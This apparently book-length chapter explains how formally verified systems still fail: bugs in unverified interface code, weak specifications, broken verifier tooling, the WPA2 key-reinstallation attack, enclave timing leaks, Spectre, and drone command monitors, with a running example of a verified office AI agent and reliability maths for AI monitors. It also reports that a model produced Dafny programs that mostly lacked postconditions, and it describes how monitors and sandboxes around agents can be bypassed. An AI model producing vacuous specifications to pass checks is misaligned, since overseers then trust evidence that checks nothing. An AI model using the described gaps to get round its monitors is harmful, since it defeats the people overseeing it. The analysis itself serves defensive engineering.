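One of Verdi's bugs came from a common misunderstanding about TCP, the protocol that carries most internet traffic. TCP delivers a stream of bytes without marking where each message ends, so a program that asks for data gets whatever has arrived so far. Verdi's interface code assumed that one call would return a whole request. If only the first 1,400 bytes of a 2,000-byte request had arrived, the code tried to decode them, failed, and crashed the server. The repair is to keep collecting bytes until the request is complete.

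The proof was correct, but it covers only what happens once the verified code receives a complete request, and the interface code failed before then.

Chapar's servers sent each other updates using UDP, a simpler protocol that can drop packets or deliver them twice. Clients A, B and C in this example use different servers:

| Step | Event | Value of `key` on C's server |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A writes "NA" under `key` | NA |
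| 2 | A writes "Request" under `key` | Request |
| 3 | B reads "Request" and writes "Reply" under `key-effect` | Request |
| 4 | The network delivers a second copy of the packet from step 1 | NA |
| 5 | C reads "Reply" under `key-effect` and "NA" under `key` | NA |

C sees the reply but not the request that caused it, which causal consistency forbids. To prevent this, each update in Chapar lists the earlier updates it depends on, and a server applies it only after applying those. But a repeated old update always passes this test, because the server has already applied everything it depends on, so the server applied "NA" again and overwrote the newer value. The algorithm assumed a network that delivers every message once. Chapar's developers replied that their guarantee holds if the network behaves as their model assumes.

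Another Verdi bug could easily appear in an agent. The interface code used line breaks to separate commands but did nothing about line breaks inside a command's text. A client could therefore hide a second command inside another, and the server would run both. If the office agent's interface code passed approved emails to the mail tool as lines of text, a line break in a subject could start another email. The tool would then send a message to a stranger as well as the one to Ben that the policy engine had approved.

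The hardest bug to classify was a stack overflow. A function in Verdi's verified source code lists the entries a slow server has missed. It calls itself once for each entry, and each call uses some of a limited area of memory called the stack. When a server more than 500,000 requests behind tried to catch up, the function ran out of stack and crashed the server that was helping the slow one. Fonseca and colleagues count this as a fault in the environment that runs the code, because the proof covered the function's answers but not its memory use. An operator whose servers crash one after another might reasonably call it a bug in the verified code.

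### Checks that passed too easily

IronFleet had no interface bugs. It also had the fewest unverified components of the three. Its problems were in the specification and the tools.

A client that gets no answer from a server will usually resend its request. If the server had already carried out the original, it must recognise the repeat, or an instruction such as "add one to the counter" will take effect twice. IronFleet's server did recognise repeats, but its specification didn't require this. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to switch the feature off, and the altered server still passed verification. IronFleet's developers already knew about the omission and did not accept that it was a bug, because their definition of correctness didn't include handling repeats. They added a comment to the code to make this clear. The disagreement matters because many programmers building on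 a verified server would assume that it handles repeats.

The worst tool bug was in the program that ran the verifier on each file and then built the system. It stopped reading the verifier's output at a line reporting zero errors, so it missed the next line, which reported any prover crash. When the prover crashed, the build program therefore accepted every program, including one that asserted a falsehood. This could happen in practice because the downloadable copy of IronFleet included incompatible libraries that made the prover crash at once.

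Fonseca and colleagues found no serious bugs in the core of a verifier, the part that checks proofs. In July 2026, however, Lean's developers fixed two such bugs in its kernel, the small program that makes the final check on every proof. According to a release note from Lean (2026), Patrick Hulin found one with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. Ramana Kumar used the other to publish an invalid disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers. Brossard (2026), in *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, reports that Lean and an independently written checker both accepted it. According to Lean's release note of 28 July 2026, the independent checker didn't have the same bug, but Kumar's proof also exploited an unrelated bug in that checker.

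Triggering either kernel fault requires a program deliberately written to exploit it, so a proof written in good faith is unlikely to do so. The faults matter more when the person or AI writing the proof has a reason to cheat.

### Testing what a proof assumes

From these bugs, Fonseca and colleagues built a testing kit called PK, which leaves the verified code alone and tests what surrounds it. It has several parts:

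- Three small programs use Verdi's interface code without the verified part. They check that messages between servers arrive intact, that messages between clients and servers do too, and that the log of past operations survives a restart.
- A fuzzer, which is a tool that feeds software random or hostile input, duplicates and reorders packets, interrupts disk writes and makes requests to the operating system fail.
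- Sanity checks give the verifier programs that it ought to reject.
- A mutation tool disables pieces of the implementation at random and runs the verifier again. If the damaged program still passes, the specification probably omits something.

The mutation tool can be slow. It needed an average of 18 attempts to rediscover the missing rule about repeats when aimed at one IronFleet function, but 8,015 when aimed at another.

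PK detects 13 of the 16 bugs. It misses the stack overflow, a faulty assertion in one of Chapar's test programs, and a fault that made the verifier report success when a user interrupted it. The kit's designers already knew all 16 bugs, so this figure isn't an estimate of the share of unknown bugs PK would find in another system. But fairly ordinary tests can detect most of these bugs once somebody has written down what the verified code requires of its surroundings.

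Fonseca and colleagues also sampled a year of bug reports from four widely used distributed systems without such proofs. Of the 555 bugs, 12 were in the protocols, with at least one in each system. Fonseca and colleagues found no protocol bugs in the verified systems, but they warn against comparing the two counts because the unverified systems have many complex features, large teams of developers, and many users who report problems.

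A better reason to credit the proofs is that a proved component fails only if programmers make two mistakes. They have to make one in the code and a matching one in the specification or the verifier, so that the check misses it, whereas one mistake is enough in unverified code.

Protocol bugs made up only about 2% of the same 555 reports, while storage and management tools accounted for 70%. A protocol bug may do more harm than most, but a team that proved only its protocol correct would still have had nearly all the bugs in that sample.

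### A verified compression library

A more recent test involved a program that AI agents wrote and proved. Ten agents produced lean-zip, a version in Lean of the widely used compression library zlib. De Moura (2026), in *Lean*, a talk by the chief architect of the proof assistant, described the result with the words "Not tested. Proved. For every possible input." One of the main theorems, in simplified notation, is:

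> For every *data* smaller than 1 GiB and every compression level, decompress(compress(*data*, *level*)) = *data*.

This is a strong and useful property, but it covers only files that lean-zip's own compressor produced. It doesn't cover the files an attacker would send, which no normal compressor would write.

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how a programmer asked a Claude agent to attack the library in April 2026. The programmer had removed all the theorems and documentation so that the agent wouldn't learn that the code was verified and give up. The agent found two bugs. It ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, completing 105,823,818 test runs, and also used several tools that detect memory errors.

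One bug was in lean-zip's parser for ZIP archives, about which the developers had proved no theorems. An archive's header states how large each compressed file is. The parser tried to allocate that much memory without checking the figure, so a 156-byte archive with a stated size of several exabytes (billions of gigabytes) crashed the program. The ordinary `unzip` program compares the stated size with the real one before it allocates memory.

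The other bug was in the Lean runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program relies on. To store *n* bytes, the runtime reserved *n* + 24, using the extra 24 for a header. A 64-bit computer can't represent numbers above 2<sup>64</sup> − 1, so larger results start again from zero. If *n* is 2<sup>64</sup> − 1, then *n* + 24 becomes 23. The runtime reserved 23 bytes but read a file into that space as though it had room for 2<sup>64</sup> − 1, overwriting whatever came next in memory. Attackers can sometimes use such an overflow to take control of a program. Release notes from Lean (2026) record a fix on 14 April, with further checks that turn similar overflows into crashes.

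A small ZIP archive could trigger the runtime bug too, because the parser passed on the size from the header without checking it. A single comparison in the parser would have stopped both attacks, although other programs would still have been exposed to the runtime bug.

The agent found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code in 105 million runs, but the theorems may not be the main reason. Lean's type system prevents many memory errors in any program, even one with no proofs, and Claude praised the type system in its own report on the code. Fuzzers of this kind also detect mainly crashes and memory errors, so they would probably miss a program that returned the wrong file without crashing. A fairer test of the proofs would compare these results with those from fuzzing an unproved compression library written in Lean.

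The programmer described the stripped-down library as "purely the verified code", although it still contained the unverified archive parser. Even someone who works with Lean can lose track of which code has been verified.

Verified file systems have also had bugs in their unverified parts. *Finding Crash-Consistency Bugs with Bounded Black-Box Crash Testing* (2018) reports that the file system FSCQ could lose data despite an explicit command to save it. The cause was an optimisation in the unverified code that connects its C and Haskell parts. *SquirrelFS* (2024) reports that, in another file system, every bug the developers' tests uncovered was in a part that neither their compiler checks nor their formal model covered.

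### Specifications that a wrong program can meet

A specification for a single function usually has a precondition *P* on its input and a postcondition *Q* on its output. The verifier checks that for every input satisfying *P*, if the function finishes, its output satisfies *Q*. *VerusEval* (2026) points out that every function passes if *P* is impossible to satisfy or *Q* is always true.

Most weak specifications are less obvious than that. Suppose a function should return the largest number in a list, but the postcondition says only that the result is at least zero. A function that always returns 0 satisfies it, even for the list 5, 3, 7. Similarly, a specification in *VerusEval* required a returned list to have the minimum length but did not require it to be one of the candidate lists.

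Some verified programs have no postcondition at all. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) followed another team's method and had Claude Opus 4.7 solve 164 programming problems in Dafny ten times each. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of the accepted ones had no postcondition. Dafny had still checked some useful things, such as that the code finishes, but not that the answer was right. The example in the prompt had no postcondition either, so the model may have copied its form. Vempaty and colleagues blame the practice of reporting acceptance as a single score, not the model or the other team's method.

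They also tested their own system, which rejects any component whose postcondition doesn't refer to a separate specification. Among its fully verified programs, 11.5% failed hidden tests on one set of problems and 14.8% on another. A weak specification is a likely cause, but a faulty translation from Dafny into Rust or a mistake in the tests could also be responsible.

### An assertion that never runs

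Experienced engineers make these mistakes too. The developers of aws-c-common, a library of basic C code that several of Amazon's security libraries depend on, wrote 169 "unit proofs" for it. Each is a short piece of C code that sets up an arbitrary input, states some assumptions, calls one function and asserts what should be true afterwards. A model checker then searches for any input that makes an assertion fail.

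Priya, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Verified Code*, spent a year moving these proofs to other verification tools to see what the original check had missed. One unit proof, for a function that swaps two entries in a queue, contained a test like this simplified one:

```c
if (a < b - 5 && a >= b + 5) {
    assert(c > 0);
}
```

The programmer wanted to check an assertion whenever `a` was less than `b - 5` or at least `b + 5`, but the code joins the two conditions with "and" (`&&`) instead of "or" (`||`). Unless the arithmetic overflows, `a` can't meet both conditions, so the program never reaches the assertion. The model checker searched for a run in which the assertion fails, found none, and reported success, as it would have even for `assert(false)`.

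The mistake had been there for at least two years. A coverage report, which lists the lines that a check reaches, showed that this part never ran, but apparently nobody noticed. Such reports are hard to use because lines often go unreached for innocent reasons. Priya and colleagues found the mistake with a tool that checks, for each assertion, whether any run can reach it.

Another unit proof reached its assertion but tested the wrong condition. The function under test multiplies two 64-bit numbers and reports an error if the product is too large. When the function reported an error, the proof should have checked that the product overflowed, but it checked the sum instead. Ten billion times ten billion is too large for 64 bits, but ten billion plus ten billion fits, so the assertion is false for these inputs. The original proof didn't cover them because its author, to save time, had limited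 one of the numbers to either 0 or the largest possible value, and the assertion is true in both cases. When Priya and colleagues removed the limit, their tool found a counterexample.

Amazon corrected the assertion by using the model checker's test for overflow. But the multiplication function also uses that test when Amazon compiles the library for verification. The corrected proof therefore compares the test with itself and checks none of the code that customers run.

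A third mistake was in the definition of a valid buffer, an area of memory with a capacity and a current length. The definition required usable memory only for the current length, when it should have required it for the whole capacity. Every correct buffer meets this weaker condition, so ordinary tests on working code could not have exposed the mistake. Priya and colleagues found it only after they allowed memory requests to fail, as sometimes happens on a real computer. Their report led Amazon to review all its proofs of this kind, and the review found many more problems.

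Priya and colleagues say they found no new bugs in the library itself, so most of these mistakes were gaps in the evidence for code that was probably correct. But their appendix describes one library function that breaks a rule of the C language and can give a wrong answer, though they don't know whether this ever happens in real use. The original check missed it because the version compiled for verification replaced that function with different code. They also don't know how many specification errors remain. Such errors also occur outside Amazon's library. *IronSpec* (2024) reports ten specification bugs across six verified systems, with at least one in each.

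### Why the counts don't give a failure rate

Verified code can break a proved property only if one of the proof's assumptions is false, so any bug that breaks such a property lies outside the proof. Although the trusted base of a distributed system includes an operating system with millions of lines, the 16 bugs were mostly in a few hundred lines of interface code, specifications and auxiliary tools. Each of the three teams had written its own interface code, so few users had the chance to find its faults.

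This is good evidence that a team should examine its interface code and specification early. In the office agent, these are the output parser, the code that extracts a path or recipient from a request, and the rules themselves. The same evidence is weaker support for the claim that the rest of the trusted base is safe, because Fonseca and colleagues did not search the operating system or the hardware. The lean-zip test went one layer deeper and found a serious bug there.

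A company also can't use these counts to predict how often its own agent will fail. The number of bugs that researchers find depends on how long they look, and the harm depends on how people use the system. Verdi's stack overflow occurs only when a server falls half a million requests behind, which might happen every week in one company and never in another. Research prototypes may also have rougher interface code than commercial products, since they were built mainly to show that the proof was possible. The counts varied even among these three prototypes, with no interface bugs in IronFleet, three in Chapar and eight in Verdi.

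## How do correct proofs fail to protect a deployed system?

The bugs in Verdi and lean-zip were programming mistakes outside the proof. A verified system can also fail when every programmer has followed the design, because a proof's assumptions simplify the real world. An attacker can use behavior that the assumptions leave out to breach the system, even though the theorem remains true. This happened to the protocol that protects most Wi-Fi networks.

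### Wi-Fi's reinstalled key

WPA2 encrypts the traffic between a device, such as a laptop, and a Wi-Fi router. He, Sundararajan and colleagues (2005), in *A Modular Correctness Proof of IEEE 802.11i and TLS*, gave a proof for its "four-way handshake", in which the laptop and router agree on a fresh key:

1. The router sends a random number.
2. The laptop replies with its own random number. Both sides can now calculate the key from the two numbers and a secret based on the Wi-Fi password.
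3. The router confirms, and the laptop "installs" the key, which means that it starts encrypting with it.
4. The laptop acknowledges this, and the router installs the key too.

Other researchers had proved the encryption itself secure. For over a decade, according to *Key Reinstallation Attacks* (Vanhoef, 2017), the only known attack was guessing the password. Then Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens showed that an attacker could decrypt traffic without learning the password or the key.

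The encryption gives each packet a number, starting near zero and rising by one each time. The laptop uses the key and this number to calculate a string of bits called the keystream. It then compares the keystream with the message bit by bit, writing 0 where they agree and 1 where they differ. The symbol for this operation is ⊕. Suppose two packets use the same keystream, 0110. The messages 1010 and 0011 become 1100 and 0101, and combining the encrypted packets cancels the keystream:

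> 1100 ⊕ 0101 = 1001 = 1010 ⊕ 0011.

The encryption is secure only if no packet number is used twice with the same key. If one is, an eavesdropper who can guess the first message can calculate the second.

Radio messages often get lost, so a router that didn't receive the fourth handshake message sent the third one again. The laptop then reinstalled the same key, which reset the packet number. An attacker between the laptop and the router could cause this by blocking the fourth message.

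Both proofs were correct. The key stayed secret, as the handshake proof had shown it would, and the encryption was secure as long as packet numbers didn't repeat. But nobody had proved that the handshake prevented repeats. Analyzing the two parts separately had seemed reasonable, because agreeing on a key and using it are different jobs, and protocol analysts traditionally assumed that encryption was unbreakable without the key.

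*A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2* (Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger, 2020) identifies three simplifications in the 2005 proof. The proof ignored the properties of the encryption, left out most of the counters, and treated the handshake as a linear sequence, without the steps that reset the counters. Any one of these would have hidden the attack. The paper describes the 2005 work as proof sketches, so it was not strictly formal verification, but a computer check of the same model would also have missed the flaw.

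The first official repair also failed. *Release the Kraken* (Vanhoef and Piessens, 2018) showed that an attacker could let a device install a new group key, which protects broadcasts to everyone on the network, and then trick the device into reinstalling the old key. The attack used messages from a power-saving mode that seems to have little to do with security.

Cremers and colleagues then built a broader model that includes repeated messages, the power-saving mode and the encryption. It pessimistically assumes that an attacker learns the key whenever a packet number repeats. Without patches, the model allows the 2017 attack. After adding two patches that Vanhoef and Piessens had suggested, they used the Tamarin prover to show that the keys stay secret. The analysis took about two hours of computing, nearly all of it on two lemmas stating that devices never reuse a packet number, a question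 the earlier proof had left out.

The new proof is also limited to the protocol's design. It does not cover side channels or individual products, such as the Wi-Fi chips that wrongly kept sending encrypted messages after a device had disconnected.

An agent could fail in a similar way. Suppose the company lets the office agent pay invoices. One proof shows that the policy engine approves each payment only once, and another shows that the payment tool correctly carries out every request it receives. If the agent framework resends an approved request because the confirmation got lost, the company pays twice even though both proofs are correct.

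### An instruction that takes seven cycles

The WPA2 proof did not cover an important question. Sancus, a research design for small processors, relied on a stated assumption that the hardware violated.

Sancus offers enclaves, which are areas of memory meant to stay private even if an attacker controls all the other software on the device. Interrupts, which are signals that make the processor pause one program and run another, can undermine that privacy. The processor finishes its current instruction before responding to an interrupt, so the delay reveals how long that instruction takes. An attacker can use this timing to infer which branch the enclave followed when a decision depended on a secret.

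In *Provably Secure Isolation for Interruptible Enclaved Execution on Small Microprocessors*, Busi, Noorman and colleagues added waiting time to hide the difference. In simplified form, if the current instruction needs *t* more cycles, the processor waits another 6 − *t*, so the total is always six. They proved that an attacker who can send interrupts then learns nothing more than one who can't. They assumed in their model that no instruction takes more than six cycles. This looked safe because a processor's documentation lists the length of each instruction.

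Bognar, Van Bulck and Piessens (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, compared the model with the actual design and found an instruction that takes seven. They also found other differences:

| In the model | In the actual design |
|---|---|
| No instruction takes more than 6 cycles | One takes 7 |
| The first instruction after an interrupt takes its usual time | It takes one cycle longer |
| An attacker can't resume the same interrupted enclave repeatedly | The attacker can |
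| There is only one enclave | Software can create several |
| Code in an enclave can't use unprotected memory | It can |

Bognar and colleagues also attacked VRASED, which lets a distant computer check what software a small device contains. *Formally Verified Hardware/Software Co-Design for Remote Attestation* (2018) had presented VRASED as the only formally verified design among the three it compared. They report numerous attacks on Sancus and VRASED, all of which falsify properties that the designers had proved. Some exploit simple programming errors. Others use attacker abilities that the models didn't include, and one is a new side channel based on devices that access memory directly. At least three other designs build on VRASED and rely on its security arguments, so they may have inherited some of its flaws.

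Bognar and colleagues searched for these differences by hand, and *Bridging the Gap* (Busi, Focardi and Luccio, 2024) automated the search with a tool called ALVIE. The tool runs many sequences of actions on a simulation of the real circuit, builds a model of how the processor behaves, and checks whether interrupts reveal a secret. ALVIE rediscovered six of the seven differences it looked for in Sancus. It missed the seventh, which involves several enclaves, because it couldn't yet create more than one. It then found two new flaws in the latest version, in which developers had already fixed the old ones. Its guarantee is statistical and covers only the kinds of action its users describe.

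One of the new flaws was that a forbidden memory access restarted the processor, although the model expected an alarm that other software could handle. The obvious remedy was to make the hardware follow the model. But Busi, Degano and colleagues, in *Exceptions Prove the Rule*, discovered that the model was insecure too. Their counterexample is a program that takes one of two branches:

| Secret | What the enclave does | When the alarm comes |
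|---|---|---|
| Not zero | Idles for 2 cycles, then attempts a forbidden write that takes 4 | After 6 cycles |
| Zero | Attempts a forbidden write that takes 6 cycles | After 6 cycles |

Without interrupts, the branches look the same. But if an interrupt arrives during the first cycle, the processor handles it before the alarm in the first branch, whereas the alarm takes priority in the second. The attacker learns the secret, which the theorem had ruled out, so in this case the theorem was false. Its proof was on paper, and Busi, Degano and colleagues recommend computer-checked proofs.

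Their repair raises the alarm a fixed six cycles after the forbidden write begins. The alarm then comes after eight cycles in one branch and six in the other, so even an attacker without interrupts can tell the branches apart. The repair makes the theorem true again by excluding such programs from its guarantee, but the secret remains unprotected, and programmers have to avoid writing such programs.

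### Timing on faster processors

The processor in Sancus is simple enough that a model of it can include cycle counts. Fast processors are much harder to model, and seL4's confidentiality proof excludes timing channels. Models of kernels usually describe how each instruction changes the registers and memory but not how long it takes. This limit is reasonable because manufacturers guarantee what each instruction does, while timing varies from chip to chip.

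Spectre, a family of attacks published in 2018, exploits this gap. While a fast processor waits for the outcome of a check, it guesses the outcome and starts on the instructions that follow. If the guess was wrong, it cancels their results, but the data they touched may still be in the cache, a small fast memory. An attacker can find out which data is there by timing later reads. A cancelled instruction can therefore reveal part of a password even though a proof about the official results remains true. Busi, Noorman and colleagues observe that side-channel attacks have broken or seriously weakened several kinds of hardware isolation.

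Timing attacks predate Spectre. Paul Kocher demonstrated them against cryptographic software in 1996. Programmers of such software now commonly write "constant-time" code, in which neither the order of instructions nor the memory addresses depend on a secret. Proofs can therefore cover some timing leaks, because a verifier can check those two conditions without a full model of the processor. Spectre can still extract secrets from code that meets both conditions, since the processor may briefly run instructions that the check didn't cover.

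Suppose a hijacked spreadsheet tool in the office agent shares a processor with the code that holds the mail server's password. A verified kernel can stop the tool from reading that code's memory, but the tool might still learn the password by timing its access to the cache they share. seL4's developers say their proofs don't cover timing, so a company could run the tool and the password code on separate machines, which removes the shared cache without any new proof.

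### Valid commands that can crash a drone

Isolation also doesn't stop a harmful message that the design allows. The HACMS engineers trusted every command from an authorised user. That is reasonable if the danger comes from outsiders, but not if an attacker takes over the ground station or is a disgruntled employee.

Amorim, Taylor and colleagues (2025), in *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks*, study what such an attacker could do to drones running two popular autopilots, ArduPilot and PX4. They consider three attacks that use correctly formed and authenticated commands:

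- The attacker opens the parachute while the drone is climbing.
- The attacker raises the limit on how fast the drone may pitch. PX4 accepts limits up to 1,800 degrees per second, but with certain other settings a pitch rate of 221 has caused a crash.
- The attacker sends more waypoints than the drone expects, and the leftover ones disrupt a later flight.

The defence adds a monitor, DATUM, that checks each command against rules about its order, its values and the state of the drone. An attacker who controlled the drone's network software could otherwise send commands around the monitor, but the seL4 kernel prevents this by isolating that software from the autopilot. This isolation provides the effect exclusivity that DATUM needs. DATUM is still necessary because seL4 alone would deliver the harmful commands that DATUM detects.

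In simulation, the monitor detected all three attacks. This result is weaker evidence than the HACMS flight tests, because the researchers chose the attacks themselves and wrote rules to match them. The full defence increased the average message delay from 3.4 to 4.1 milliseconds for ArduPilot and from 1.0 to 6.9 milliseconds for PX4, and the drones remained controllable.

Rules are difficult to write correctly. The sample rule for the pitch limit multiplies three settings together, one of which is zero by default, so taken literally it would reject every positive limit on a drone with default settings. The parachute rule could also stop a skilled pilot from opening the parachute to avoid a collision.

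### A sandbox with the wrong settings

The isolation around an AI agent can also fail simply because someone misconfigures it. Suppose the company tests the office agent with invented invoices in a sandbox that should have no internet access, but an administrator leaves a connection open. The agent's test emails could then reach real suppliers.

A sandbox proven correct enforces whatever configuration it receives, so it will allow internet access that the testers meant to block if the configuration permits it. Someone also has to check the configuration against what the testers intended. This is easiest if the test needs no internet access, because it is easier to check whether a connection exists than whether a list of permitted connections is right.

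### How fast do unverified layers lose their value?

An ordinary network or sandbox can offer protection despite its flaws, as long as exploiting them takes more effort than an attacker will make, but the effort required can fall quickly. In the original attack on WPA2, an attacker who targeted Android, macOS or OpenBSD had to win a difficult race condition, because these systems otherwise rejected the unencrypted message that triggers the key reinstallation. By 2018, Vanhoef and Piessens had found a way to use an encrypted message instead, so the attacker no longer had to win the race.

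One such case shows that a single new idea can make a difficult attack much easier, even if nobody changes the system under attack. But a company can't use one case to estimate how much its own defences weaken each year.

A more capable attacker can't make a true theorem false, but may find its false assumptions sooner. People took more than a decade to notice that WPA2 could repeat packet numbers. Assumptions that are false but hard to exploit become less useful as attackers improve, unlike true ones.

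### Changes after the proof

An assumption can also be true when a team finishes its proof and become false later. The office agent's verified loop might stay exactly the same while people change things around it:

| Later change | Assumption that becomes false |
|---|---|
| An administrator puts a link to the payroll folder inside the reports folder | No link in the reports folder leads out of it |
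| An update to the mail tool lets it attach files from web addresses | The tool's only effect is to send the approved message |
| A new setting gives every process the mail server's password | Only the code behind the loop can send email |
| Ben sets his mailbox to forward everything to a private account | Email to an approved recipient stays inside the company |
| The company moves the agent to a shared server | No untrusted program uses the same processor |

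None of these changes touches the verified code, so if the team reran Dafny, it would still accept the proof. Each change may also look harmless to the person making it, who might not know that a proof depends on the old arrangement.

A team can catch some of these changes automatically. Whenever the agent starts, a short program could check the reports folder for links that lead outside it, and stop the agent from starting if it finds one. Busi, Focardi and Luccio did something similar for Sancus by running ALVIE on successive versions of the design. For the six flaws ALVIE could test, they confirmed that each repair worked and that no later version undid it. Ben's forwarding rule is harder to catch, because the mailbox may be on a system that the agent's developers don't control.

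Replacing the agent's model doesn't affect the PocketFlow theorem. But if a language model assigns the labels that a policy engine relies on, updating that model can make the engine's main assumption false.

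## How much does one proved component reduce the chance of failure?

Because any assumption behind a proof may be false, a company needs probabilities to judge how much a proof would help. Engineers faced this problem in the early 1990s at the Sizewell B nuclear power station, where either of two systems can shut down the reactor. The primary system runs about 100,000 lines of software, while the secondary is hard-wired and much simpler.

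The primary system's target was a probability of failure on demand (the chance that it fails on a randomly chosen occasion when it has to act) of at most 0.001. Nobody thought it plausible to claim that its software had no faults. The secondary system was simple enough that it might have no design faults. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) shows how to combine a claim about one system's probability of failure with a claim that the other may have no faults.

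### Why multiplying failure rates goes wrong

Suppose two components each fail once in 1,000 demands. If their failures were independent, both would fail on one demand in a million. But some demands are harder than others. If 1% of demands are hard, and each component fails on a tenth of the hard ones and none of the others, each still fails once in 1,000 demands overall. Both, however, fail on 1% × 10% × 10% of demands, or one in 10,000, which is a hundred times more often than if their failures were independent.

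Experiments have shown that engineers can't assume programs will fail independently, even when separate teams wrote them for the same task. The same is true when one language model checks another, because an invoice worded to fool the first may well fool the second.

### A component that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby avoid this problem by considering the probability that the simpler component is perfect, meaning that it will never suffer a critical failure, however long it runs. Its probability of imperfection is the chance that it contains a fault that could cause such a failure. This can be pictured as the share of programs with such a fault among all those that similar teams might have written for the same job with the same methods.

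Call the complicated component A and the simple one B. Let *p*<sub>A</sub> be A's probability of failure on demand, and let *p*<sub>B</sub> be B's probability of imperfection. There are four possibilities on a random demand:

| | B is perfect | B is imperfect |
|---|---|---|
| A succeeds | The system works | The system works |
| A fails | The system works, thanks to B | The system may fail |

The system can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect, so

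> P(system fails) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect) = *p*<sub>A</sub> × *p*<sub>B</sub>.

The first step is an inequality because Littlewood and Rushby pessimistically assume that an imperfect B fails whenever A does, though it might still work on a given demand. The probabilities can be multiplied because whether B is imperfect doesn't depend on the demand. A hard demand makes A more likely to fail without making B more likely to contain a fault. If *p*<sub>A</sub> is 0.001 and *p*<sub>B</sub> is 0.01, the system fails on at most one in 100,000 demands.

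This is a hundred times better than A alone, but not all of the improvement is due to the proof, because an unproved monitor can also be very good. Suppose B has no proof and a 50% chance of containing a fault, but a faulty B misses only one in 50 of A's failures. The system then fails on 0.001 × 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.00001 of demands, the same figure as before. A proof gives people a reason to believe B is good without measuring how often a faulty version would miss A's failures.

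### When the doubts are linked

Nobody knows *p*<sub>A</sub> and *p*<sub>B</sub> exactly, so an assessor has to estimate them, and a reason to doubt one may be a reason to doubt the other. For example, if A fails a test because its developers misunderstood the requirements, the assessor should worry about B too. Suppose the assessor sees a 10% chance of such a misunderstanding:

| Requirements | Chance | *p*<sub>A</sub> | *p*<sub>B</sub> | *p*<sub>A</sub> × *p*<sub>B</sub> |
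|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understood | 90% | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.0000001 |
| Misunderstood | 10% | 0.0091 | 0.091 | 0.00083 |
| Average | | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.00008 |

The average estimates are again 0.001 and 0.01, but the average of the products is about eight times larger than the product of the averages.

Littlewood and Rushby deal with this by adding a third number, *C*, the probability of a fault common to both components. They assume that a system with such a fault is certain to fail. If *C* accounts for every link between the assessor's doubts, then

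> P(system fails) ≤ *C* + (1 − *C*) × *P*<sub>A</sub> × *P*<sub>B</sub>,

where *P*<sub>A</sub> and *P*<sub>B</sub> are the assessor's average estimates for the case without a common fault. With *C* at 0.00001 and the other two at 0.001 and 0.01, the bound is about 0.00002.

Half of that bound comes from *C*, which a stronger proof of B can't reduce. Rushby's *On the reliability of Monitored Systems* repeats the calculation with a probability of imperfection ten times smaller, and the bound falls only to 0.000011. The value of *C* follows UK nuclear practice, which recommends claiming no less than 0.00001 for common faults, however good the evidence looks.

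The other two numbers need different kinds of evidence. Random testing can support claims about A down to about 0.0001, but Rushby calculates that testing for a failure rate of one in a billion would take 114,000 years. For B, Littlewood and Rushby consider values between 0.01 and 0.0001 credible, though they admit that nobody has experience assessing a probability of imperfection.

### Nearly perfect components

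A component that fails on average once in 10,000 demands will almost certainly fail within 100,000 demands. A component with a 99% chance of being perfect has at least a 99% chance of never failing, however long it runs. But no amount of testing can show that a component is perfect, because one with an extremely rare fault would pass the same tests.

Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017), in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, therefore relax the requirement. They call a component quasi-perfect if its probability of failure on demand is at most some tiny number ε. If *p*<sub>B</sub> is now the chance that B is not even quasi-perfect, the bound becomes

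> ε × (1 − *p*<sub>B</sub>) + *p*<sub>A</sub> × *p*<sub>B</sub>.

A reactor might need its protection system 100 times in 50 years, so an ε of 1 in 10,000 gives about a 99% chance that the system never fails in that time. A monitor that has to stop 100,000 forbidden actions would need an ε of 1 in 10 million for the same chance of no failure.

This change makes testing much more informative. In one example, Zhao and colleagues set ε at one in a million and compared 1,000 failure-free tests with ten million. The upper limit on the probability of imperfection stayed at about 0.76, while the limit on the probability of not being quasi-perfect fell from 0.76 to 0.00014.

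Their bounds can also be too conservative to be useful. Suppose an assessor is 95% confident that A fails on fewer than one in 100,000 demands, and 95% confident that *p*<sub>B</sub> is below 0.01. The average chance of system failure could still be as high as about 0.05, because the remaining 5% of probability could all fall on a system that always fails. If the assessor is also certain that A's chance of failure per demand is at most 0.001 and that *p*<sub>B</sub> is at most 0.1, the bound drops to about 0.000005.

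A reviewer asked whether assessors who might face legal consequences would be willing to supply such numbers. Zhao and colleagues replied that an assessor who can't supply them should decline to make the claim. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) describes a related difficulty with safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough. One method of scoring them adds up the doubt in each claim, so confidence in an argument with 20 claims that are each 95% certain falls to zero.

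### The cost of false alarms

At Sizewell B, either component can make the reactor safe. A monitor has a different role, because A does all the work and B can only interrupt it. The monitor can miss a real failure, but it can also interrupt when nothing is wrong. Littlewood and Rushby add up the two risks:

> Risk per unit of time ≤ *c*<sub>1</sub> × (*M*<sub>1</sub> + *F*<sub>A</sub> × *P*<sub>B1</sub>) + *c*<sub>2</sub> × (*M*<sub>2</sub> + *F*<sub>B</sub> × *P*<sub>B2</sub>)

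The first half covers missed failures and the second half covers false alarms. For each kind of error, *c* is its cost and *M* is the rate at which parts shared by A and B, such as a sensor, cause it. *F*<sub>A</sub> is how often A fails, and *F*<sub>B</sub> is how often a faulty monitor raises false alarms. *P*<sub>B1</sub> is the chance that the monitor has a fault that makes it miss failures, and *P*<sub>B2</sub> is the chance that it has a fault that makes it raise false alarms.

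If A rarely fails, the monitor has few opportunities to miss a failure, but it can raise a false alarm at any time. Littlewood and Rushby therefore suggest that 0.001 is good enough for *P*<sub>B1</sub>, but that *P*<sub>B2</sub> may have to be as low as one in a million if false alarms have serious consequences and no tests show that *F*<sub>B</sub> is small.

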